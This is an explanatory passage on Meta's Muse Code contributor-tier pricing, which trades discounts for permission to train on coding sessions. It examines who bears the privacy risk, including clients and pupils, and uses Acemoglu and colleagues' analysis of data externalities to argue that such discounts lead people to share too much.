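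The choice became less explicit for people who subscribe to Muse Code instead of paying by the token. Amplifying's *Muse Code* (2026) reports that by 12 October, subscriptions started in contributor mode, and users had to turn it off to keep later work out of training. It lists no separate price for users who turn it off. This is training by default, much like that of the free chatbots, and it removes what was unusual about Meta's offer. Meta's pages were confusing about the default even at launch. The launch post said Muse Code "starts on a contributor tier", while the configuration guide named the standard model as the default, according to eesel's *Meta Muse Code pricing*.

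Customers who wanted to keep their data from Meta got more ways to do so. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta says it doesn't receive or train on prompts that customers send to its models through another company's platform. In mid-October Meta also released Muse Spark Open, whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other companies can run themselves. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that five companies offered it, but all charged the same $1.25 and $4.25 as Meta's standard tier.

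On 9 November, Meta probably introduced a cheaper way to refuse permission to train. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, with no training condition attached to the price. Ember's name also lacks the word "contributor", which all the earlier discounted models had. If Meta's standard terms apply to Ember, the example session costs 15 cents without any permission to train, only 3 cents more than the contributor tier. Ember's rates triple for requests above 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), but an agent can usually work through a million tokens in smaller requests.

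Ember is a smaller model, so the two prices aren't for the same product. But TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) reports that it scored 36 on a general index of ability, compared with 37 for Muse Spark 1.3. For a task that Ember can do equally well with the same number of tokens, the cost of refusing would have dropped from $1.555 to 3 cents overnight. There is no reason to think a coding session lost 98% of its training value that day. The price gap depends on what else is for sale, which is another reason not to use it to estimate the value of the data.

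### Does an explicit price solve the problem?

Meta's original offer answers several complaints about training by default. Developers have to pick a model with "contributor" in its name, so those who pay by the token are unlikely to agree by overlooking a setting. Those who agree get a discount, and those who refuse know what it costs them, so they can decide whether privacy is worth that much for a particular job. dev.ua reports Narayanan's view that the discount could push companies to work out which of their data is confidential and which they could share to save money. Many companies have probably never done this, and it would be useful even if they then refused the offer.

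The discount attracts people with less money first. A freelancer who runs ten sessions a day for 20 days would pay $335 a month at the standard price and $24 as a contributor. Someone earning a large salary can ignore the difference, and an employee's company usually pays it. For many freelancers, especially in poorer countries, the standard price may be unaffordable. The discount helps them, because they might otherwise have a worse tool or none, and forbidding it would take that benefit away. But if low-income programmers supply most of the training data, they also bear most of the privacy risk, while everybody can use the improved models, including companies that paid to keep their own code out of the training data.

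Some contributors also get the discount by sharing other people's data. Vercel warns that an agent can read terminal output, generated files and neighbouring folders, so Meta may receive more than the developer meant to send. A contractor asking for help with a harmless script might have a client's passwords in the next folder. The contractor saves $1.555, but the client bears the risk and may never learn about it.

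Under Meta's terms, the developer is responsible for preventing this. ConductAtlas reproduces the rule that contributors "must not submit sensitive, confidential, or personal information". They must also confirm that they have the rights to everything they send. Before training, Meta takes steps to separate the content from the customer's account. This does little to protect a client whose unreleased code is in the text, because Meta acknowledges in the terms that its models may still produce output "similar or identical" to that content for other people.

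Developers can send confidential work to the standard model, but they have to separate it themselves because Meta provides no way to exclude part of what goes through the contributor tier. The problem is greater when the developer has built an app. If a homework helper runs on the contributor tier, the developer gets the discount and Meta may train on pupils' questions. Meta requires such apps to have an accurate privacy policy and forbids developers to submit personal information, but pupils may still enter it.

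### When one person's data reveals another's

Even a contributor who sends only their own work can reveal information about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses markets in which one person's data also gives the buyer information about others. This lowers the price of data, because someone whose information has already leaked through other people has less privacy left to protect and will sell for less. As a result, people share too much, at prices that don't cover the harm.

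Suppose two small firms jointly developed a sales forecasting method, and each still uses its own version. The first values keeping its version secret at $10 a month because it plans to publish the method soon, while the second values secrecy at $100 a month. The discount would save each firm $15 a month, and training on either firm's sessions would reveal 90% of the other's version.

On its own, the second firm would refuse. But the first accepts, since it gains $15 and loses only $10. The smallest discount the second firm will now accept is

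value of its secrecy × (1 − share already revealed)

which is $100 × 0.1, or $10. So it accepts the $15 too. Between them, the firms save $30 and lose secrecy worth $110. Both decisions were sensible, and an observer who saw only the sales would think that the second firm had never cared much about its secret.

Training rarely reveals 90% of anything, so the numbers exaggerate the usual risk, but programmers' work overlaps a great deal because they share codebases, clients and former employers. Much of the overlap is harmless or even helpful. When a contributor corrects a common mistake, the next model may avoid it for everybody, so a discount then encourages sharing that would otherwise be too rare. But one session can contain both a useful correction and a client's secret, and Meta charges the same price for either.

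Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't fix the low prices for data and can make things worse. A second buyer of sessions might offer the two firms more for their data, but would give neither a reason to consider how its sharing affects the other. The researchers propose a trusted intermediary that transforms the data before the platform gets it, so that what one person shares reveals less about those who refused. A modest version for coding agents would let a client or employer register a private codebase. A filter on the developer's computer would then keep matching files out of requests to Meta.
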